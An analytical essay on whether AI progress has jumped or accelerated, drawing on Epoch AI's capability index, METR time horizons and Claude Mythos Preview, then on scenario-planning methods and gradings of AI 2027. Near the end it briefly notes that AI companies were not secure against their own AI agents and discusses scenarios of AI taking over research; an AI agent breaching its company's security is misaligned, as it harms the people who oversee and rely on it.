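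The mathematics count comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The old rate was therefore below one a year, and the lead is more than 33 years. This is the only series in the table that passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

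Even this does not require a sudden change in AI's ability. A problem counts as unsolved until someone completes a proof, so AI could have come steadily closer to solving many of them without raising the count. This rate cannot last long, because it would use up the remaining 68 problems in a little over a year.

### The break in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to finding jumps. It combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after models reach the maximum on individual tests. Its scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models up to early 2025 that did not use step-by-step reasoning, and another to the reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024.

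On the day those two came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the older line was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of roughly 6 points a year. Reasoning models then improved at more than twice that rate. By this measure, AI capability both jumped in 2024 and began a lasting acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this with four measures. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. Separate lines for the two kinds of model predicted best on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and doesn't let them use outside tools.

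The three measures out of four that show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Tasks that are harder to check may have seen less acceleration, though WeirdML is only weak evidence of this because it had just a year of data from before reasoning models. The share of measures that show acceleration is therefore not an estimate of the share of all tasks at which AI sped up.

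The cause is also less certain than the two lines suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* earlier put the break at April 2024 on the index and October 2024 on METR's series. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, points out that a fitted line puts METR's break in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out. Several models without step-by-step reasoning already lie on the faster trend. Reasoning may have arrived alongside another cause, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks and learn from the results.

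After the break, progress on the index was very steady. From September 2024 to June 2026, no record-setting model was more than about six weeks ahead of Epoch AI's line. The index shows no further jump in that period, although news outlets reported many breakthroughs.

Then in November, according to Globaia, which compiles data on AI progress, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The old trend line would have reached about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction range of 164 to 174. That would put Fable 5.2 five months early and at the top of the range, but part of the apparent jump could come from a change in the scale. Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks, and GPT-4's score fell from 126 to 122 between the two sets of figures. A fair comparison would use a trend fitted to the recalculated scores.

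### Time horizons near the limit of the test

METR's time-horizon series should show whether a jump affected long tasks, but it can barely do so now. The longest time horizon METR had measured by April 2026 was about 17 hours, already past the 16-hour limit for reliable results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 before January 2026. If a new model could do month-long projects, METR would see that it had passed nearly every task but could not tell how far ahead it was.

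Whether a model is above the trend can also depend on the success rate used. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. METR reads both figures from one fitted curve, so the difference means that the model's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer. It had improved more at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing shorter ones.

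The kind of task makes an even bigger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On these tasks, the AI can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the program passes. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at METR's rate. The estimate comes largely from experiments by one researcher, who had expected a factor of only 4. Still, it suggests that AI could leap ahead on one kind of work while the standard measure stayed on trend.

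### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it publicly. On its own version of the capability index, Anthropic put the model 5.8 points above the trend that its earlier models had followed closely. The trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead.

Anthropic also divided the slope after a chosen model by the slope before it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the announcement, reports a ratio of 1.86 if the break comes at Opus 4.5 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) and 4.28 if it comes at Opus 4.6 (from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year).

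The two ratios differ so much because they spread one surprising score over different lengths of time. For a single jump measured from one model to another, the ratio is roughly:

ratio = 1 + lead / time since the break

Mythos came about two months after Opus 4.6, so a five-month lead gives a ratio of 3.5. Measured from Opus 4.5, which came out 4.4 months before Mythos, the same lead gives 2.1. The actual figures differ somewhat because the earlier models were not exactly on the trend line either. A ratio of 4.28 could therefore come entirely from one good model and a short interval, rather than from a dramatic change of pace.

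The lead had several plausible explanations. Anthropic credited human research and kept the details secret. Mythos also seems to have been larger than the company's Opus models, and a gain from size could be temporary if later models grew no faster than before. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were two to four months behind the industry's trend on Epoch AI's public index. A jump for Anthropic was therefore not necessarily a jump for AI as a whole.

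Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was close to the old trend. This was weak evidence for some readers' view that Mythos had been an outlier, because nine days was far too short for Mythos to have helped build the new model, and Opus 4.7 was not meant to be the company's most capable model.

The AI Futures Project lengthened its estimated doubling time for coding uplift from about two months to 3.5 months, on the assumption that Mythos was only temporarily ahead.

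### Telling a jump from a new slope

A one-off jump and the start of an acceleration look the same when a single model is released, so telling them apart requires later models. The table shows how far ahead of the old trend AI would be after a five-month jump, depending on the pace of progress afterward.

| Months after the jump | Old pace | 1.3 times the old pace | Twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
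| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 12 | 5 | 8.6 | 17 |

New models also scatter around any trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setting model runs from about three months behind the trend line to four months ahead. If the pace of progress doubles, the lead over the old trend exceeds that range after about four months, but if the pace rises by 30%, this takes more than a year. Several models can reveal a change sooner than one can, as a Redwood Research author found. Opus 4.5 alone had hardly changed the author's expectations, but Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

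The change in 2024 was large but took time to recognize. On its release, o1-mini was 4 points above the older trend but still inside Epoch AI's 90% range for that trend. Three months later, o1 was 8 points above the trend and clearly outside the range, which was enough to establish that something had changed. The new path was still uncertain in April 2026, when Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted the data well and so could not give a precise growth rate.

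The best later evidence on Mythos comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. In its November 5 report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October.

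A single five-month jump halfway through that year would produce a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.6, depending on how analysts fit the line. METR's central estimate is higher, but its interval just includes the top of that range. The change in METR's estimates is more informative, because after a one-off jump the ratio should fall as more models arrive. Instead it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could support a single step at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

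That seems right for Anthropic, though "rule out" is a little strong. The evidence for the whole industry is weaker, because the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. Globaia gives METR's two explanations. If Anthropic trailed its competitors in 2025, part of its speedup was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more heavily to these benchmarks, their later progress looks slower than it was, and 1.4 is too low.

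The unreleased models are also an example of a private advance. Suppose a company usually releases models six months after training them, then releases one immediately. Outsiders will see a six-month jump even if research never sped up. If the company holds models back longer than usual, a real acceleration can look like steady progress. Outsiders who have only release dates cannot separate research progress from release policy. Sarma and colleagues therefore want AI companies to track how much of their research AI is doing, in a standard format they could share. METR had this kind of access, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers still have to rely on METR's judgment.

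The forecasters changed their minds quickly. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

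That forecast depends on whether the pace has doubled and whether it will keep rising. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. If AI's help raised the pace once and the pace now holds steady, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the forecasters' model gives four to five years of progress in 2027. Both paths fit the scores up to October 2026, and they will be hard to tell apart until several more models have finished training.

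## How scenarios can include sudden jumps

Scenario writers cannot wait for those models to finish training. They have to put a jump into the story or leave it out before anyone knows whether one is coming, and the usual test for choosing scenarios pushes them toward leaving it out:

1. Planners accept a future as plausible only if someone can give a credible causal path to it from the present.
2. They usually build that path from present trends and the causes they already know about.
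3. A jump departs from those trends, and often nobody can name its cause in advance.
4. So planners tend to reject futures that contain jumps, even when some jump is quite likely.

The argument is slightly too strong, because a causal path does not have to follow a trend. Shell's planners expected the oil price to break sharply from its past pattern, and they could explain why. The argument holds better for jumps with hidden or unknown causes, and in real workshops, where planners seldom apply the test strictly. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes plausibility in the standard workshop method as the participants' negotiated view of what seems broadly reasonable. A group that has to agree will probably find it easier to agree on a continuation of current trends.

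### Missing breaks in published scenarios

Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt looked for discontinuities in 22 scenario studies for their 2005 paper *The Future Shocks*. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), 11 of the studies had none. Ten of the other 11 relied on group discussion and qualitative judgment rather than a formal procedure. None of the studies based on a computer model included a discontinuity.

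These researchers use "discontinuity" to mean more than leaps in technology. *Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005) gives the collapse of communism and the emergence of the Internet as examples. The count is still striking, because scenario planners often recommend their method as a way to prepare for such events.

In 1999, a US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies of American security and found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns. Yet people could imagine a large terrorist attack on the United States, because the commission's own main report warned of such attacks two years before September 11. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) reports that in the early 2000s the UN's climate panel explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from its emissions scenarios.

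This is good evidence that scenario writers omit breaks, but weaker evidence that the plausibility test is the reason. *Global Discontinuity* offers four explanations: a belief that the world changes gradually, scientists' reluctance to speculate, governments' need for consensus, and the convenience of smooth equations. A better definition of "plausible" might help with the first two, but it would do little for a report that many governments have to approve.

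In the conventional scenario method, planners choose the two most important uncertainties, use them as the axes of a grid and write a scenario for each corner. According to the European Environment Agency, Postma and Liebl think in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* (2005) that this method systematically excludes surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent or logically impossible.

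A scenario grid might use spending on AI chips and the pace of AI progress as its axes. One corner then combines falling spending with very fast progress. A training method that needs a tenth of the compute could cause both, since companies would get better AI and need fewer chips. A planner who thinks chips drive progress will drop this corner as inconsistent, although it contradicts only that theory.

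### Why the likeliest story is too calm

Writers can also leave out jumps unintentionally by picking the most likely course for each month. Lifland gave the example on AXRP of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer using this method would leave the event out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A two-year scenario without the event is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong about it than right.

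Suppose there are ten independent kinds of extraordinary event, such as a leap in AI capability, the theft of a model and a war over Taiwan, and each has a 3% chance of happening each month. The expected number of events in two years is 10 × 24 × 0.03, or about seven.

| Extraordinary events in 24 months | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| 1 to 3 | 7% |
| 4 to 10 | 82% |
| 11 or more | 11% |

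The story with no events is still the most likely single story, about 32 times as likely as one whose only event is a theft in the ninth month. But only one story has no events, while 240 have exactly one and more than 8 trillion have exactly seven. Each eventful story is very unlikely, but together they make up almost all of the probability. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step therefore ends up with a future calmer than about 1,499 out of every 1,500.

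Real events are not independent. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a chip shortage and a stock market crash. If all ten events always happened in the same month, 48% of two-year periods would have none, although the average would still be about seven events per period. Shared causes make calm periods more common and put more events in the others. They also make omissions more serious, because a writer who leaves out the war also misses its consequences.

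Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few extraordinary events, and that the team perhaps should have sampled more. But he said each one gives critics more to object to, since any particular extraordinary event is very unlikely.

### Giving the jump a cause

A writer can make a jump plausible by explaining what would cause it. In AI 2027, AI takes over AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Readers can follow these steps even if they doubt the speed. For Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners revise long-timeline scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects of several weeks on its own.

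Automated research explains acceleration better than it explains a sudden rise in level, and it is only one route to a jump. Suppose a small team at a company that has automated little of its research finds a training method that is ten times as efficient. Anyone watching for automated research would see nothing unusual until the new model came out. Forecasters who make every fast scenario depend on automated research are in effect assuming that no such discovery will happen.

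Writers can work out the consequences of such a discovery without knowing its technical details. For example, they can consider which companies could copy it and how much those companies' existing chips could then do. Readers may find invented details more satisfying, but those details are probably false and give no further reason to expect the discovery.

### Adding a branch

When scenario writers can name a cause for a jump but not its date, they can write one version with the jump and one without. The Centre for Future Generations did this when it split its Plateau scenario at the results of a large training run, even though it had dropped sudden takeoff from its list of factors.

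AI 2027 also branches, but too late to test the takeoff. Its two endings split at the vote on whether to slow down, when AI has already taken over the research. Lifland told AXRP that the second ending shows what success might look like and which decisions would matter. The team also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Those are good reasons to branch at the vote, but the scenario has no branch for readers who doubt that automated coding leads to a takeoff within a year.

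If a jump could come in any of 24 months and be small, medium or large, there are 72 possible branches with one jump. Planners can reduce that number by asking when their own position would change. Suppose a government plans to open an AI testing center in January 2028. It would have testers in place for a jump after that date but not for an earlier one. Two dates may therefore be enough, one before the opening and one after, because the exact month of an early jump would hardly matter.

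When a scenario has two branches, they also look equally likely. AI 2027 rated the race ending as more likely than the slowdown, and a writer who adds a jump should likewise give its rough probability. Otherwise some readers will assume the jump has an even chance of happening, and others will give it little weight.

### Drawing events at random

Lifland's remark about sampling suggests a procedure that would correct the calm directly:

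1. List the kinds of extraordinary event and give each a monthly probability.
2. Go through the story month by month and use random numbers to decide which events happen.
3. After each event, change the probabilities of the others where it would affect them.
4. Write the causes and reactions, then repeat the whole procedure to get several stories.

Writers who draw sudden events at random from a list, using a monthly chance for each, will get about the right number of surprises on average, and they can't place each one where the plot needs it. If they publish the list before drawing from it, a critic who finds the theft of a model absurd has to argue that its chance is well below the listed 3% a month.

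Nobody knows the monthly probabilities of a jump well. Epoch AI's capability index shows one clear jump in the 39 months from March 2023 to June 2026, or 2.6% a month. But with only one event, the 95% range runs from less than 0.1% to about 14%. Writers could draw one set of scenarios using a low jump rate and another using a high one, to see whether their advice changes.

Sampling works poorly for very rare events. In a set of five two-year stories, an event with a 3% monthly chance will be missing from all five only 2.6% of the time, but one with a 0.5% monthly chance will be missing 55% of the time. The rarer event might do the most damage, so planners should deliberately put it in one story and state that they did. Statisticians studying rare cases similarly include more of them than chance would provide, then give each one less weight.

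### Working backward from the outcome

Planners can assume that a jump has happened instead of looking for a path to it. Postma and Liebl recommend asking what must happen for an unlikely future to come about. They also recommend deliberately including elements that seem paradoxical, to test the assumptions behind claims that those elements are inconsistent.

Suppose that in March 2028 a company has AI that reliably completes month-long software projects, two years ahead of the trend. The table lists four ways this could have happened.

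| Possible cause | Sign beforehand | Who could soon have similar AI |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that needs far less compute | Perhaps none | Anyone who learns the method |
| A training run many times the usual size | Chip orders and electricity use | Companies with as many chips |
| AI doing most of the company's research | Records inside the company | Perhaps nobody, if its lead keeps growing |
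| A model the company had held back for a year | Staff and outside testers know of it | Rivals that have also held models back |

The exercise gives planners a reason to take the jump seriously and helps them see which policies might work for each cause. A government that controls chip exports could limit the spread of AI that came from a giant training run, but not of AI that came from a method that needs little computing power. The table also shows where to look for warnings, and that one of the causes may come without any.

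Derbyshire and colleagues suggest finding outcomes to work back from by asking workshop participants for "surprising" values instead of "plausible" ones, since their experiment found that people treat "plausible" much like "probable". A wider range of numbers doesn't include a causal story, but participants can add one afterward by asking what would produce the extreme value.

Working backward from a jump can show that it is possible by some route, but it is a poor way to estimate how probable the jump is. People can think of a path to almost anything, and Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause can make an outcome seem more likely than it did alone.

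### Preparing without knowing the cause

In *Preparing for the future*, Derbyshire and Wright (2014) argue that the standard method's emphasis on how events cause one another limits its value as preparation, partly because it gives a misleading impression of how useful early warnings are. They propose an "antifragile" method, a term for things that gain from shocks, which leaves causation out. Planners can use it instead of ordinary scenarios or alongside them.

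A hospital can keep a way of working without its computers even if it doesn't know why they might fail. Similarly, a ministry could keep a team free to test any new AI model within a week, whether the model came from a discovery or from a larger training run. Wright and colleagues mention exit clauses in contracts and spare resources as ways to stay flexible. Sarma and colleagues write that plans for difficult scenarios are often useful in easier ones.

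Spare capacity costs money every year, even when nothing happens. Planners must also decide what to keep spare, and for AI that often depends on the cause of the jump. Inspectors who know how to find large data centers would be valuable after a jump that came from using more chips, but nearly useless after one that let people train the same AI on a few hundred chips. Planners who ignore causes must either pay for both kinds of preparation or prepare only for effects that every cause shares.

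Three years later, the same two researchers called for more analysis of causes in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* (Derbyshire and Wright, 2017). They objected that planners concentrate on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, the thing that sets a change in motion. Aristotle's other causes are the material (what a thing consists of), the formal (how it is arranged) and the final (what it is for).

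The efficient cause of a jump in AI capability might be a discovery that nobody can predict. The other causes are easier to observe. Companies already own huge numbers of chips on which they could immediately use a new method (material). They compete closely and keep their methods secret, so each has a reason to use a discovery quickly and quietly (formal). They are also trying to automate AI research (final). Forest managers similarly judge fire danger from dry wood and wind without knowing where the spark will come from.

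A planner can describe a credible path from the present to a jump, with good evidence for most of it, without specifying the trigger. This is the best reply to the objection that plausibility tests exclude jumps. Like most causal paths, such a path will not show when the jump will happen.

The two proposals conflict only if planners replace causal analysis with the 2014 method. Whether they should depends on how often there is evidence before a jump. AI jumps seem likely to be preceded by some evidence, because training and running advanced AI takes chips, electricity and staff. That favors studying causes first, while keeping some general capacity to respond to jumps that come without warning.

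### How models limit sudden change

A forecasting model's equations can also rule out a jump before anyone judges whether it is plausible. *Global Discontinuity* criticizes the models behind climate scenarios for this, because they use continuous equations and parameters fitted to the past. The modelers sometimes wrote dramatic stories to accompany the projections, but the projections still changed smoothly.

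The AI Futures Model has a similar limit. It converts effective compute into a score on Epoch AI's index, and because effective compute grows smoothly, the score does too. The model can produce accelerating growth, including time horizons that double ever more quickly, but it cannot simulate a new training method that puts AI a year ahead overnight unless someone changes the inputs by hand.

Forecasters could add sudden jumps to their simulations. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year on average, and each month brings a 1% chance of a discovery that multiplies it by ten. The chance of at least one such jump in two years is 21%. But past growth already includes the effect of past discoveries, so adding jumps on top of the trend would count some progress twice. The jumps contribute an average of 0.12 tenfold gains a year, so to keep the same average, forecasters would have to lower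 ordinary growth to 0.88 tenfold gains a year, or a factor of about 7.6. Growth would then be a little below the trend in most simulated years and far above it in a few.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model did not account for the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new methods during a takeoff. Researchers may find a better algorithm, but the AI doing the research won't improve until the company trains a new version. The forecasters therefore began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

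Retraining time limits the average pace of progress, but it can make each step larger. If research makes training 10% more efficient every week and a training run takes 12 weeks, each new model gets about a 3.1-fold efficiency gain at once. Companies can make the steps smaller by updating a model during or after training. Still, a forecast of slower takeoff can include larger differences between one model and the next.

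Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, then used judgment to adjust the model's results for takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead set a minimum takeoff of six months. If the model gave a 20% chance of a takeoff shorter than that, the adjustment would reduce it to 15%. Halstead did this because real AI research has many more steps than the model, and some of them may have to happen one after another. The forecasters had overlooked the delay from retraining, so it was reasonable to suspect that they had missed others.

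Halstead also limited how long a takeoff could last, because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and production. Each simulation was equally likely to have a limit of two years, five years or ten years, or no limit. This halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years. Lifland made the model's takeoff faster for similar reasons, and also to account for the automation of the wider economy.

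These adjustments are sensible, but the six months and the one-in-four chance are judgments rather than measurements. Someone who reads only the final curve might think the low probability of a three-month takeoff comes entirely from the model, when part of it comes from a forecaster's view of what the model left out. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by publishing the curve before and after each adjustment.

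### Causes nobody has thought of

Events can also happen without any earlier evidence that anyone could have found. Wright and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that people can express as probabilities from "unknown unknowns", which people cannot list. Sampling draws only from listed events, and a planner who works backward considers only the causes that come to mind. The broader analysis of causes can leave the trigger unspecified, but only if the planner already understands the jump's other causes.

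Planners can add an entry for "something not on this list" and use experience to estimate how many events it should cover. They could count the large events in a past period and check how many appeared in scenarios people wrote beforehand. If those scenarios included 60% of the events, and planners expect seven events from their current list, they could expect about five more from outside it. They could use that estimate as a rough guide to how much money and staff time to keep in reserve. They would still not know what the five events were, or whether they would speed AI up or slow it down.

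People who forecast AI dates have mostly assumed that unknown factors will cause delays. In August 2026, Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of obstacles that nobody had listed. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, and he now thinks the later date was closer to the truth. His experience supports moving dates later, and so does the structure of the forecast, since a causal chain can fail at links the forecasters forgot. However, a discovery they hadn't listed would bring the dates forward.

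## How published scenarios compare with events so far

Several published scenarios are now old enough to compare with what happened. To grade one, a forecaster lists the claims that events could contradict, checks what happened by each date, and decides whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and adjusts its remaining dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies this method to the group's own scenario.

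The relative pace is:

pace = time a change takes in the scenario / time it takes in reality

In AI 2027, the leading AI company's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in about October, so the rise took about six months rather than the scenario's two and a half or so. People who graded the scenario put the actual pace at 44% of the predicted one.

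In AI 2027, takeoff begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends a year later, at 33 months. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would begin 28 months after publication and end at 44 months.

| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
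| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

This calculation stretches every later stage by the same factor. But AI could reach full coding automation a year late and then improve as fast as in the scenario, or hardly improve. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the dates in the last row to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A scenario is also harder to score than a set of probabilities. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 200 events, anyone can check whether about 140 of them happen. A scenario describes a single path that can be compared with history only once, so a close match could be luck. Readers mostly hear about the scenarios that came true. If 100 people each wrote a scenario with a 2% chance of closely matching events, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

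### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote one for 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026.

The story gets the order of the main technical steps right. In it, companies turn models that predict text into chatbots, train them to write "notes to self" before answering (now called chain of thought), and then combine them into groups of agents that check one another's work. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said that he had asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology, and that he was lucky to get the years right. He was also right that AI revenue would be high enough by 2023 to recoup training costs, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

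The table shows some of the misses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the timing errors, and Collier's interview covers most of the others.

| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI matches people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI agents learn partly by playing games | Companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
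| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026 | More than a billion do |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps | This mostly did not happen |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Of 35 claims, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader, an outside reader, spent only about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition.

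The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, offers a rough comparison. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came fully true. Kokotajlo's 54% is impressive next to that, since he was predicting up to three years ahead. But his 35 claims include easy ones, such as that hype about AI was building in 2022, while the report's predictions are meant to be clearly falsifiable.

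The grader had the impression that the technical claims held up better than those about society. Kokotajlo's explanation of the propaganda miss suggests why. In 2021 he thought technology companies were using moderation to favor the political left, and he extended that trend to a future in which AI did it better and conservatives built their own internet. Then the companies' politics changed. He had a causal path, but one of its links depended on what a few executives would want in three years' time. (He is still unsure how much covert influence AI has, because the people who run bot networks do not publish their results.)

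This record is some reason to take AI 2027 more seriously, though Kokotajlo does not put too much weight on it. AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI that learns continuously, new model designs and automated research. Correctly predicting the move from chatbots to agents does not show that a forecaster can also predict a takeoff.

### AI 2027's first nine months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states that its goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade it on that. A February 2026 grading covers events up to the end of 2025 and puts overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

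| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | About October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The graders thought most of the qualitative claims were on schedule. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and those agents struggled to gain wide use, while coding agents caught on quickly.

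The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged the predictions. Grouping them into categories before averaging gives 58% to 66%, while treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. That is sensible because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute.

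The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is graded. They grew at 66% of the pace shown in a graph the team had shared, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Readers in 2025 had seen the graph, so a strict grader would use the 66% figure.

Uplift, the effect of AI on its own development, did worst, at 17% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast because it drives the takeoff, and that the 65% mostly reflected other things, such as benchmark scores and data centers. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario, so their predictions were too high throughout but rose at about the right rate.

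Suppose, for example, that uplift rises from 1.25 to 1.5 in the scenario but actually rises from 1.05 to 1.3. The increase is the same, but a grader who measures from the scenario's 1.25 will count only a fifth of it. The 17% figure does exaggerate how slowly AI improved. But the scenario's high starting point is still a real error in the forecast, because AI has further to go before it automates coding.

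Some claims are too vague to grade because they can be read in more than one way. The scenario describes AI models as "frequently updated", and the graders noted that companies were releasing models more often. But one reader commented to the AI Futures Project that they had taken the phrase to mean companies would retrain a model every day or week on the latest news, which had not happened.

### The August 2026 estimate

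By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's pace. Some of the improvement was real. In a spring discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland had already noted that AI companies' revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before, and that valuations had caught up with the scenario's $1 trillion figure for April 2026.

The graders had also changed what they measured, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. Dropping SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, would tend to raise the average, while dropping compute, which was mostly on schedule, would tend to lower it. The graders could have also published the August result for the February set of measures to show how much of the rise came from faster progress.

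AI 2027's largest error was predicting that public attention to AI would keep rising. The survey the team had chosen to track this showed no increase. The team suspects it chose a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but changing the measure afterward can make almost any prediction look correct. It would be better to record the miss and add a second measure for the next grading.

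The scenario's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also mostly wrong. In it, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority. The graders doubted this had happened, because they would probably have heard about it. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap, putting China's best models about six months behind when the graders found a gap of about seven.

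AI companies' security was worse than in the story, where the leading company can protect itself against professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The graders did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents, although the files containing the models might be better protected. Weaker security makes the theft in the story more plausible, but the story's wrong prediction about China removes part of the reason for the theft.

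All three of these errors concern what people and institutions would do. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has the same weakness.

### Gradings by outsiders

The first outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. That is a large delay for a scenario published only in April. If events take five months instead of four, they are moving at 80% of the predicted pace.

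*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions. In spring 2026, its author classed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. That is a success rate of 51% across all 53 predictions, or 87% across the 31 with a clear verdict. The author also writes that most of the predictions about capabilities are running behind. This seems inconsistent with classing only four as behind, so some of the late ones are presumably among the 13 "emerging" predictions.

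The tracker claims that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026. The tracker matches this to an AI in the early 2027 part of the story, so it counts the event as about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead matches Mythos to a passage about late 2025, in which learning to code also makes the leading model a good hacker. On that reading, Mythos was a few months late.

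FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's timelines, finds another parallel in politics. In the scenario's May 2027 section, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or influence because others fear they will leak secrets. In February 2026, the US defense secretary labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. The events are loosely similar, but a reader in 2025 could not have used the passage to predict a dispute between the Pentagon and an entire company.

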